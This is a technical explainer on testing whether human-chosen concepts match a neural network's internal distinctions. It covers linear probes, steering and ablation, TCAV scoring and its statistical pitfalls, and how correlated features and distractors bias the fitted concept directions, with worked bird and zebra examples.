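# Testing whether human-chosen concepts match a model's internal distinctions

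## What it means for a network to have a concept of its own

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird species, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure adjusts the network's millions or billions of numerical weights until its outputs are close to the right ones. The resulting program works, but its makers cannot read it to see how. Interpretability research tries to explain how it works. In much of this research, people look for concepts they chose beforehand, such as "striped" in an image classifier, "bone spurs" in a medical network, or "refusal" in a chatbot.

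It is difficult to tell whether a network draws the same distinction as the researchers, or whether they introduced it through their examples, labels or fitting method. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that someone can identify across different contexts. They stress that such a unit may have no natural description in human terms. A network may well use concepts that nobody has a word for, and a familiar word may fit one of them only roughly.

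### Activations, directions and probes

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using its weights, and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for a given input is the activation at that layer. Activations in a large model contain thousands of numbers, but suppose a bird classifier has a middle layer with only three. A photograph of a dark-winged bird produces x = (2, 1, 4) at that layer, and a photograph of a pale-winged bird produces y = (1, −2, 4). Each list is a point in a three-dimensional space.

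A direction in that space is also a list of three numbers. Take r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1 because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The dot product of an activation with r comes from multiplying matching entries and adding up the results:

x·r = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 4 × 0 = 2

y·r = 1 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0 = −1

Because r has length 1, these numbers are the projections of the two activations onto r, or how far each activation extends in the direction of r. A direction gives one number per photograph. If that number is high for dark wings and low for pale ones across many photographs, r is a candidate for the network's encoding of dark wings.

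Early work looked at single entries of the list, called neurons. Many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated to a human observer, which is one reason researchers moved on to directions. This move assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a concept corresponds to a direction, that the projection onto it measures how strongly the concept is present, and that adding the direction changes the network's behavior to match. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples, such as information that a network spreads over several interacting subspaces.

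To find a direction, researchers usually fit a linear probe. They label a set of photographs as dark-winged or not, run them through the network, record the activations x, and look for weights w and an offset b such that w·x + b is positive for the dark-winged photographs and negative for the rest. In the toy layer, w = r and b = −0.5 work, giving scores of 1.5 and −1.5. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then test whether the rule works on photographs they didn't use to fit it.

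A probe only reads. To find out what the network does with a direction, researchers alter the activation in the middle of the computation and let the remaining layers run on. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

x′ = x + αr

With α = 3, the pale-winged photograph's activation moves from (1, −2, 4) to (2.8, 0.4, 4), and its projection rises from −1 to 2, the same as that of the dark-winged one. Ablation takes the component along r out:

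x′ = x − (x·r)r

Ablating the component along r changes the dark-winged photograph's activation from (2, 1, 4) to (0.8, −0.6, 4), whose projection onto r is 0. Ablation can show that the output depended on that component, while steering can show that a push along r is enough to move the output in a particular way.

### Readable, used, own variable

A researcher who asks whether the bird classifier has the concept "wing color" could mean any of three things, each a stronger claim than the one before. Wing color is *readable* if a probe can recover it from the network's activations on new photographs. It is *used* if changing its encoding changes the species prediction as a change in wing color should. It is the network's *own variable* if the computation depends on wing color itself, rather than on something that tends to accompany it (a marsh in the background), something broader (the color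 of the whole bird) or something narrower (a dark patch at the wing tip).

A probe can read a property from a network's activations even when the network doesn't use that property. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and, in one version, a coat or a dress in the bottom half. The task was to tell coats from dresses, but in training the digit always matched the right answer, and the networks relied on it. On mismatched test images their accuracy fell to 0% in the worst group, but a probe on the last convolutional layer could still tell coats from dresses with high accuracy. Ravichander and colleagues found much the same with language in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). They built versions of a training task in which a chosen linguistic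 property could not help with the answer, and their probes still recovered the property.

A failed probe is weak evidence too. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that an experimenter who uses a linear decoder is making an assumption about which formats the rest of the system can use. The network may hold the information in another format.

Showing that a network uses a concept requires changing something, such as the photograph itself, and observing the output. Waterbirds is a dataset of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on a version in which every bird matched its background, and it got only 38.4% right in the worst combination of bird and background. The same network reached 94% when the background was plain grey, so it could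 recognize the birds, but the background often overrode them. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure this kind of reliance for each image by keeping the bird, removing the background cue, and recording how far the score of the predicted class drops.

Wang and Lu also tried to undo the cue's influence inside the network by replacing the activations at the cue's original location with those from the altered image. This worked in early layers but did little in later ones, because the cue's influence had spread beyond that location and still affected the prediction. Someone who intervened only at that location in later layers would have wrongly concluded that the background did not matter. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that unchanged performance after ablation does not prove that the ablated information was unused, because a network may hold the same information in more than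 one place. Successful steering is also ambiguous, since one push can affect several features at once.

The step from "used" to "own variable" is the hardest, because a concept can pass tests of readability and use in a network that does not represent it. Suppose that in the researcher's photographs 95% of the dark-winged birds stand in marshes and 95% of the others do not, and that the classifier computes habitat but nothing about wings. A probe for wing color will find the habitat direction and score 95% on new photographs from the same collection, so wing color passes the readability test. Steering along that direction will raise the scores of marsh species, most of which have dark wings, as the researcher predicted, so wing color also passes the test of use. The mistake shows up only in photographs that break the correlation, such as a dark-winged bird in a parking lot or a pale-winged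 one in a marsh. Distinguishing wing color from overall color requires another set of photographs, in which the body is recolored and the wings are unchanged.

Neuroscientists have debated a similar case for decades. Baker and colleagues describe how a region of the frog's brain called the optic tectum responds to small dark moving spots and mediates the frog's strike at prey. Researchers agree that this activity causes the strike, but they still dispute whether it stands for "frog food" or "small moving objects", and its causal role alone cannot settle the question.

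The philosopher Harding (2023) proposed a further condition alongside information and use: an activation must be able to *mis*represent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this as a test of whether something is a representation, because representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. The condition is still relevant to the bird case, because we have to know which variable the network has before we can count its mistakes. A high projection for a pale-winged bird in a marsh is an error if the direction encodes dark wings, but correct if it encodes marshes.

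### Do shared tasks require shared concepts?

The problem would be smaller if networks had to arrive at human concepts anyway. Many people in machine learning believe something like this, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) lays out the reasoning. The argument is that networks now perform tasks that only humans could perform before, and humans perform them using concepts, such as objects in images and grammatical rules in sentences. Networks must therefore have developed the same concepts, and those concepts must be located somewhere in the network's parts.

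The early layers of trained image networks closely resemble edge detectors that engineers designed by hand. Layers trained on one image task also work well on another after a little further training, which would be hard to explain if they had learned only quirks of the first dataset. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* cites work by McGrath and colleagues (2021), who probed the chess network AlphaZero for many human chess concepts and reported when and where each one appears. Because this evidence comes from probing, it bears on whether the concepts can be read from the network.

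Sharing a task with people is weak evidence that a network shares their concepts. A network could correctly separate sweaters from shoes by overall shape, which defines the classes, or by pleats and laces, which people also notice. It could also use fine fabric texture that people ignore, or backgrounds that happen to differ in one dataset. Freiesleben's main evidence that networks use features foreign to people comes from adversarial examples, such as a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice. He follows Ilyas and colleagues (2019) in holding that networks learn patterns that reliably predict the class in ordinary images but that people do not use. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, and speculates that most of the concepts useful for pure prediction are non-human.

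Freiesleben is more critical of the claim that single units hold the concepts. A well-known study by Bau and colleagues (2017) assigned a concept to a unit when the image regions that activated it overlapped by as little as 4% with the regions people had labeled with that concept. Up to 37 units in one network met that standard for "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units of this kind reduced performance on the affected classes by around 8% on average. These results are evidence against one unit per concept, but a network could still hold a concept in distributed form, such as a direction across many units.

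Barez and colleagues discuss the related idea that independently trained networks converge on similar internal representations. They find decent support for recurring features and circuits, but much weaker support for the stronger claim that the representations themselves converge. Even full convergence would only show that networks share representations with one another. Humans might still group the same photographs differently.

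### Why the choice of concept matters

If the task does not guarantee that a network uses particular concepts, the experimenter must choose which concepts to test. A supervised test starts from labels, so it gives evidence only about the labeled property. For example, a researcher who fits a probe for wing color gets a wing-color direction and a score, but this result can't show that the classifier uses habitat unless someone has labeled habitat too.

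Habitat is a plausible rival. Nguyen, Chen and Nguyen (2023), in *Leveraging Habitat Information for Fine-grained Bird Identification*, note that it is one of the four major cues ornithologists use to identify birds, and they made classifiers slightly more accurate by adding it. Overall color is an even closer rival. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, examined a standard set of 11,788 bird photographs with attribute labels and found that the colors of neighboring parts are strongly correlated. A bird with a yellow belly, for example, usually has a yellow breast and yellow as its main color. They also trained networks to predict such attributes and then edited the bill out of a photograph. The networks still predicted the bill's color, length and shape with high confidence.

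In a cleaner experiment, they used computer-generated scenes of solid shapes. In the training images, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) always appeared together or not at all. On new images where one could appear without the other, the networks detected the torus with 99.5% accuracy and the icosphere with 43.1%. The networks had learned to detect one shape and used it to predict both. Test images that kept the two together would not have revealed this.

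More labels of the same sort do not remove the ambiguity, because examples never fully determine a concept. Freiesleben illustrates this with concept activation vectors, which are directions fitted to a set of example images. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the set, the direction may stand for "orange". Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, adds that a network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. He connects methods that choose from a fixed list of concepts with what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called the "bad lot" problem, in which the best candidate on a list can be wrong because the right one is missing.

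Fitting a probe will also turn up some direction for almost any set of labels. Four points in three dimensions that do not all lie in one plane can be sorted into two groups in 16 ways, and a linear probe can fit every one of them perfectly. The same holds in higher dimensions, so in a layer of 4,096 numbers a probe can typically fit 4,097 photographs without error, even if the labels come from coin tosses. Testing the probe on held-out photographs catches the crudest cases. As a further check, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. They call the difference selectivity, and Barez and colleagues recommend the check as standard practice. A probe that scores 95% on wing color and 60% on random labels has a selectivity of 35 points. If it scored 93% on random labels, its selectivity would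 be only 2 points, and the 95% would mean very little.

Selectivity reveals when a probe can fit any labels, but not when a probe trained on wing-color labels has found a habitat direction instead. Habitat correlates with the real wing colors and not with the random ones, so such a probe still has high selectivity.

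## Concept activation vectors: from a set of examples to a score

A linear probe can give a direction for wing color, but it doesn't measure how much the species prediction depends on that direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to measure this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Their standard example tests whether stripes matter to the output of an image classifier that recognizes zebras. An analyst collects photographs of striped things, and the method uses them to fit a direction and returns a number between 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues named the direction a concept activation vector (CAV) and the whole procedure Testing with CAVs (TCAV).

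The method can test concepts that the network never had labels for, without retraining the network. Researchers still use it. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) applies CAVs to systems that grade the speech of second-language learners.

### Fitting the vector

The analyst starts with two sets of photographs, one of striped objects and one chosen at random. The striped set can be small; for one experiment, Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from a search engine. The analyst then picks a layer, runs both sets through the network, and records the activation a that each photograph produces at that layer.

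Next the analyst fits a linear probe to separate the two groups of activations. With y = 1 for striped photographs and y = −1 for random ones, the fit looks for the vector v and offset b that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ L(y, v·a + b)

L is a penalty for poor separation. A common choice is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(v·a + b)). A striped photograph with v·a + b = 2 has a loss of 0, one at 0.3 has a loss of 0.7, and one on the wrong side of the boundary at −0.5 has a loss of 1.5.

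The points where v·a + b = 0 form a flat boundary between the groups. The vector v is normal (perpendicular) to that boundary and points toward the striped side. The CAV is v scaled to length 1, which the analyst then treats as a direction to move in.

Subtracting the average activation on random examples from the average activation on concept examples also gives a concept vector, and takes less computing than training a classifier. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, compared the methods on a table of income data and found that subtraction gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing.

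Before using a CAV, the analyst can test its classifier on photographs that weren't used to fit it. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers for colors did well at every layer they tried, while those for objects and people improved in later layers. They also ranked other images by how close they were to a CAV. The pictures of stripes closest to a CAV for "CEO" were pinstripes, presumably because the example photographs showed executives in suits.

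### Counting positive sensitivities

The remaining layers turn the activation a into a logit for each class, which is the raw score before the network converts it to a probability. Write h(a) for the zebra logit. The sensitivity of one photograph to the concept is the rate at which this logit changes as the activation moves along the CAV:

S = lim(ε→0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a)·v

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the logit rises with each number in the activation, so S is the dot product of this gradient and the concept activation vector. Computing S amounts to steering along that vector with an infinitely small step.

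The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs with positive sensitivity:

TCAV = (number of zebra photographs with S > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

Suppose a layer has two numbers, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), and there are four zebra photographs:

| Photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | yes |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | yes |
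| 3 | (−1, 0.2) | −0.6 + 0.16 = −0.44 | no |
| 4 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04 | yes |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. The fourth photograph counts as much as the second, although the second's sensitivity is more than 17 times as large. If the fourth sensitivity were −0.04 instead of 0.04, the score would fall to 0.5, which analysts read as "no consistent effect".

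Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their score uses only the sign of each sensitivity and that it could use the size as well. Captum, an open-source interpretability library, reports both a sign score and a magnitude score. The magnitude score is the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of the absolute values of all sensitivities. In the example, that gives 1.34 / 1.78, or 0.75 again, but reversing the sign of the fourth photograph's sensitivity lowers it only to 0.73.

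A score near 1 also means less in layers closer to the output. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, point out that the rest of the network after a layer is closer to linear when that layer is nearer the output. If it is exactly linear, every photograph has the same gradient, so all the sensitivities have the same sign and practically any direction, meaningful or not, scores 0 or 1.

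They also tested whether the derivative, which describes an infinitely small step, predicts the effect of a real change. They trained a network on microscope images of lymph nodes after raising the contrast of the cancerous tissue, so that contrast became a cue. Then they changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how far the prediction moved. For pairs of images, they checked whether the CAV method correctly identified the one more sensitive to contrast. Taking a step along the CAV and measuring the change in probability was right 92% of the time. The derivative was right 45% of the time, which is below chance, though it reached 68% to 70% in three later layers. TCAV is meant for whole classes rather than single images, so errors on individual images may partly cancel, but the class score is still a count of these same derivatives.

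### Repeated runs and the test against 0.5

Any two sets of photographs yield a CAV, even if both are random. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues fit the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new random set each time. They then run a two-sided t-test on the resulting scores. With mean score m and standard deviation s, the test statistic is

t = (m − 0.5) / (s / √500)

They keep the concept only if the p-value falls below half the usual threshold, a Bonferroni correction for making two comparisons.

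If both sets are random, swapping them reverses the vector and turns a score of 0.75 into 0.25, so the scores of random vectors average about 0.5. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) fit 30 CAVs per concept and another group of CAVs from pairs of random sets. They then compare the two groups' mean scores using Welch's t-test with a threshold of 0.01. Their random groups often average very close to 0.5.

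A significant result means that the average score reliably differs from 0.5, but the difference can be tiny. If the 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the denominator of the t-statistic is about 0.0045. A mean of 0.515 then gives t = 3.4, which easily passes the test.

Repetition also deals with variation in the TCAV score, which larger random sets often don't reduce. Wenkmann and Garreau proved, under mild assumptions, that the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They confirmed this on images, tables, text and models that combine images with text. In most of their settings, however, the variance of the TCAV score hardly fell as N grew. They attribute this to photographs whose sensitivity is close to zero. If a photograph's true sensitivity is exactly zero, a better CAV brings the estimate closer to zero, but the estimate is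 still equally likely to land above or below it. The TCAV score might therefore be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

Given 2,000 random photographs, Wenkmann and Garreau would therefore split them into many smaller sets and average the scores. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, would instead fit one CAV to all 2,000 and replace the yes-or-no count with a graded vote, Φ(S/τ). S is a photograph's sensitivity, τ is the standard deviation of that sensitivity across refits, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If τ is 0.1 for all four zebras above, their votes are 1, 1, 0 and 0.66, for a score of 0.66. Changing the fourth sensitivity to −0.04 lowers the score to 0.59, whereas the ordinary score would drop from 0.75 to 0.5. In their mathematical model, a softer setting that reproduces the average of the split runs has about a third less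 variance. The two recommendations are compatible, since averaging helps those who keep the yes-or-no count, and the graded vote removes most of the need for averaging.

Researchers disagree about how well the t-test protects against misleading results. Kim and colleagues report that it rejected a misleadingly high score for "dotted" on zebras in one layer, and that "striped" ranked first in every case that passed the test. Pfau and colleagues applied the test to pairs of concepts and classes that seemed unrelated, such as textures for great white sharks and colors for aprons, and found a significant effect in every layer they examined.

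They propose a permutation test instead. It shuffles the labels among the concept photographs, fits a vector to the shuffled labels, scores it, and repeats this 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled vectors whose scores are at least as far from 0.5 as the real one. Suppose the real concept scores 0.8, while half the shuffled vectors score 0.1 and the other half 0.9. A t-test would show a clear difference between 0.8 and the shuffled average of 0.5, but every shuffled score is farther from 0.5 than 0.8 is, so the permutation test gives a p-value of 1.

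For shark textures, replacing the t-test with the permutation test lowered the rate of false alarms from 100% to 60%. Measuring a real step instead of the derivative lowered it to 13%, and correcting for testing several layers lowered it to 0%. The network may use texture to recognize sharks, so some of these alarms may be genuine. But a test that accepts every concept can't help an analyst choose between them.

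### Relative CAVs

The analyst can also train a relative CAV by replacing the random photographs with examples of a contrasting concept, such as brown hair when the concept is black hair. The negative set can combine several concepts, so that "striped" is compared with "dotted" and "meshed" together. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, including those on zebras and on retinal images.

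The choice of comparison set changes the direction. Suppose that in the bird classifier one activation number rises with dark wings and another with marshes. Photographs of dark-winged birds in marshes average (2, 3), and random photographs average (0, 0). The difference, (2, 3), points more toward marshes than toward wings. If the comparison set instead contains pale-winged birds in marshes, with an average of (0, 3), the difference is (2, 0), which has no marsh component. An analyst can remove a competing concept this way only if they thought of it and could find pictures of it.

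With just two concepts, reversing the comparison reverses the vector, so their scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. An example in Captum's documentation shows 0.58 and 0.42. The second score adds no information, and one concept can score higher than the other even when the class depends on neither. The review *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) therefore recommends relative CAVs for finding the most relevant concept in a set, but not for deciding whether a concept is relevant at all.

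### Captions, saliency maps and retinas

On two widely used image classifiers, many of the scores matched common sense, with red mattering for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and huskies for dogsleds. Others pointed to bias, such as a high score for "female" in the class "apron". These results are plausible, but that is weak evidence that the method works, because it is supposed to reveal when a network departs from human expectations.

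Kim and colleagues therefore built a case in which they could find out independently what the network relied on. They added a one-word caption to the bottom of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. At a noise level of 0, the caption always matched the picture. At 0.3, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word, such as "rabbit", instead. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level, and each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

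They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. A network that relied on the picture should still do well, and one that relied on the caption should do badly. For the TCAV scores, they fitted one CAV to the pictures of a class and another to images with the caption intact and the other pixels shuffled.

For cabs, accuracy without captions was high at every noise level, and so was the score for the picture concept. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. This agreement is the paper's strongest evidence, because the accuracy figures don't depend on any CAV. But the case is an easy one, because a photograph of a cucumber looks nothing like the printed word "cucumber", while analysts usually have to separate concepts that resemble each other or occur together.

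Kim and colleagues used the same networks for a comparison with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. They recruited 50 people online and showed them maps from networks trained with fully reliable or fully random captions. The participants rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their ratings correctly identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

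That is evidence against two kinds of saliency map, but it doesn't show that people do better with TCAV, because the 2017 paper doesn't describe a group that worked from TCAV scores. Yeh and colleagues later wrote that people given the scores could almost always identify the right model, but they give no figures.

The medical case involved a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. Grades run from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe), and doctors assign them by looking for particular signs, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels or scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, the signs doctors look for had high TCAV scores, and an irrelevant sign had a low score.

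At level 1 the network departed from the doctors' rules. A type of aneurysm more typical of level 2 had a fairly high score. The network also often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, as one would expect if it gave these aneurysms too much weight. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to put less emphasis on them. The match between the score and the errors makes this explanation credible, but confirming it would require editing the aneurysms out of retinal images and checking whether the grade drops.

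### Which claims the score and the test address

On their software page, Kim and colleagues describe TCAV as a way to understand which signals a network uses for prediction. The procedure produces three results that support different claims.

The CAV classifier's accuracy on new photographs is evidence that the concept is *readable*. Schnoor and colleagues likewise use accuracy to judge whether a network encodes a concept, and sensitivity to judge whether the network uses it.

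The TCAV score gives only limited evidence about whether the network uses a concept. It is the share of a class's photographs for which a tiny push along the fitted direction raises the class's logit. It doesn't measure how much the logit rises, what a realistic change would do, or how much of the prediction the concept accounts for. Yeh and colleagues describe a separate "completeness" measure for the last of these, based on how much of the network's accuracy one can recover from its concept projections alone. If the network is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 10% of the time, and the best reconstruction from the concepts is right 50% of the time, completeness is (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.5.

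The significance test checks whether the score depends on one particular draw of random photographs. In practice, as Nicolson and colleagues note, every run uses the same concept photographs. A confound in that set, such as marshes behind the dark-winged birds, therefore influences all 500 vectors, and the test cannot detect it.

Neither the score nor the test therefore addresses whether the concept is the network's *own variable*. Yeh and colleagues conclude that TCAV captures association and not causation. The derivative does describe a causal effect of the activation on the output, but the link between the fitted direction and the concept's name rests on association.

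TCAV can give a different result from the causal concept effect, which is the model's average output when someone sets the concept to present minus its average output when someone sets it to absent. For example, a network might depend only on whether an animal is black or white, in data where most cats are white and most dogs are black. "Cat" may appear to matter under TCAV, but its causal concept effect would be zero, because turning cats into dogs of the same color would not change the output. Measuring the causal concept effect requires either direct control of the concept or a generative model that can change the animal without changing its color.

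## What a fitted concept direction really picks up

A CAV can fail to represent its concept even when the analyst has plenty of photographs, correct labels and a classifier that separates the two sets perfectly. Training the classifier produces whatever weights tell the sets apart. TCAV then treats those weights as the direction in which activations move when the concept appears, but the activations may actually move in a different direction.

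### Separator and signal

Suppose a layer produces two numbers. A concept c, such as stripes, is either present (c = 1) or absent (c = −1). The brightness of the photograph, d, varies widely around zero and has nothing to do with stripes. The first number mixes the two, and the second carries brightness alone:

a = (c + d, d)

| Stripes | Brightness d | Activation | First number minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
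| present | 4 | (5, 4) | 1 |
| absent | 4 | (3, 4) | −1 |
| present | −4 | (−3, −4) | 1 |
| absent | −4 | (−5, −4) | −1 |

A linear classifier with weights (v₁, v₂) computes

v₁(c + d) + v₂d = v₁c + (v₁ + v₂)d

Brightness only adds noise to this sum, so the best weights cancel it, with v₂ = −v₁. Scaled to length 1, these weights are (1, −1)/√2, and they classify every photograph correctly.

Suppose the network's output is d, so stripes don't affect it. The gradient is (0, 1), and the sensitivity along the CAV is −1/√2, or about −0.71, for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 0. Refitting the CAV with new random photographs gives nearly the same vector, so the score is significant in the t-test, and the analyst concludes that stripes consistently count against the class. But the CAV has a negative weight on brightness only because this cancels the effect of brightness on c.

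Subtracting the average activation without stripes, (−1, 0), from the average with stripes, (1, 0), gives the direction (2, 0). The sensitivity along this direction is zero, which is correct. But the direction is a poor classifier, sorting only about 58% of photographs correctly if brightness is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, recommend the difference in means for this reason. Researchers in brain imaging had already found that classifier weights mix the signal with "distractors", meaning anything in the data unrelated to the label. Pahde and colleagues borrow their solution, which reverses the regression. Instead of predicting the concept label t from the activation a, it predicts each number in the activation from the label:

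h = cov(a, t) / var(t)

With two labels, this vector points in the same direction as the difference in means. They call it a Pattern-CAV.

To test it, they needed concepts whose true direction they could measure. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of another dataset, and generated cartoon birds whose species depends on a single body part. They could then produce the same image with and without the concept and record how the activation changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on all three datasets, the Pattern-CAV was closer to that change than the weights of a standard linear classifier were, although the classifier weights separated the images better. The comparison favors the Pattern-CAV a little, because the average of those paired changes is itself a difference in means. But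 the paired change is still the right reference for a sensitivity score, which is supposed to describe the effect of adding the concept.

They also found a simpler flaw, which is that classifier weights depend on the scale of the activations. If one activation number is 1,000 times as large as the others, the classifier needs only a tiny weight on it, so the CAV barely points in that number's direction even if it encodes the concept. Rescaling the activations before fitting fixes this, but analysts often don't do it.

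The two kinds of vector are the ends of a continuous range. Ridge regression is a linear fit with a penalty λ on large weights, and Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show that with equal-sized sets and a large penalty it gives nearly the same direction as the Pattern-CAV. In the striped example, with a brightness variance of 25, the ridge direction is proportional to

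(25 + λ, −25)

With λ = 0, this is the separator. With λ = 225, it is proportional to (10, −1), which is close to the difference in means, and the sensitivity shrinks from −0.71 to −0.10. The sensitivity is still negative for every photograph, so the TCAV score remains 0.

A related problem affects the difference in means itself when the concept set is small. Schnoor and colleagues derive how much this vector varies from sample to sample:

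Cov(v) = Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

Here Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the activations without and with the concept, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the variance falls roughly as 1/N when the random set grows and the concept set stays fixed. Adding random photographs therefore shrinks only the first term.

With 50 striped photographs, the second term contributes 25/50 = 0.5 to the variance in the brightness direction, so the set's average brightness will typically differ from the true average by about 0.7. Suppose it is 0.7 too high. With random sets of 50, the vector leans toward brightness in about 84% of runs and away from it in the rest. Each run scores 1 or 0, and the average of 0.84 easily passes the t-test, although stripes have no effect. With random sets of 5,000, the vector leans toward brightness in practically every run and the score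 rises to 1, so the extra random photographs make the score more stable but less accurate. An analyst can detect this error by splitting or replacing the concept photographs as well as the random ones, and by checking the size of the sensitivities.

### Training a probe without the concept

In real photographs, other properties are rarely independent of the concept. Suppose striped things tend to be brighter, so that d averages 1 with stripes and −1 without. The averages are now (2, 1) and (−2, −1), and their difference, (4, 2), points partly toward brightness. With this direction, an output equal to d has a sensitivity of 0.45 and a TCAV score of 1. The separator still gives −0.71 and a score of 0, so both methods are wrong, with sensitivities of opposite sign.

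Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a probe can do from such correlated features alone. They used ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and photographs of 148 kinds of object. For horses, the procedure was as follows:

1. Fit an ordinary probe to 50 photographs with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on more photographs without horses, and keep 50 that it mistakes for horse photographs.
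3. Fit a new probe to separate those 50 mistakes from the original 50 photographs without horses.
4. Test both probes on 100 new photographs with horses and 100 without.

The new probe's direction is a false-positive CAV. It can detect horses even though its training set contained none. Averaged over the 148 objects, such probes were 74% accurate, compared with 81% for ordinary ones. Guessing would give 50%, so they kept about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over guessing.

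The two directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Ordinary CAVs for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

The 0.62 partly reflects the procedure, because the new probe's training photographs were selected using the ordinary probe. Some of the photographs that the ordinary probe misclassified may also have shown animals that resemble horses, rather than fields and fences. The comparison shows that 81% accuracy is weak evidence of a horse direction, but it doesn't measure how much of the ordinary CAV comes from the background.

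Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues provide better evidence for that. They replaced the backgrounds of the test photographs with random images, and accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for ordinary probes and from 80% to 54% for Pattern-CAVs. Some of the drop may be because cut-and-paste images look unnatural. But for probes fitted to match hand-drawn outlines of the objects, accuracy fell only from 63% to 59%, so the altered images still contained usable information. The best version of those probes reached 61%, not much better than guessing.

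Maps of the image regions that contributed to each probe's score hinted at the cause. The probe for "car" responded to stretches of road. The probe for "building" often responded to the upper corner of the image, possibly because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. When the researchers subtracted the component that the "car" CAV shared with its false-positive counterpart, synthetic images that strongly activated the direction contained much less road and vegetation.

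More varied examples help ordinary classifiers but not Pattern-CAVs. If grass appears in 99 of 100 horse photographs, the one horse on a beach hardly changes the average that a Pattern-CAV uses, but a classifier can shift its boundary to fit it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend Pattern-CAVs when examples are scarce and classifiers when there are many. Pattern-CAVs, the remedy for distractors, therefore do nothing about correlated features and may make them harder to remove.

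Fitted directions can still contain something specific to the concept, along with whatever else they pick up. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for "dog" on all 1,000 classes that ResNet50 recognizes, 117 of which are dog breeds. With every fitting method, a step along the dog direction raised the score of a dog breed about 70% of the time, while most other classes stayed near 50%. However, several late layers showed no clear rise for dog breeds, even though concepts tend to be easier to read in later layers.

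Control tasks, the random-label checks that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, would not reveal that a horse probe relies on pasture, because pasture predicts horses but not random labels. False-positive CAVs provide a complementary control by keeping the correlated features and removing the concept.

### When the correlation is in the auditing data

Hospitals and regulators often want to check a trained network for shortcuts, such as diagnosing cancer from a ruler in the picture. To do so, they collect labeled images, called auditing data, which may contain correlations that the training data did not. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) shows that in that case, probes and CAVs can report a shortcut that the network could not have learned.

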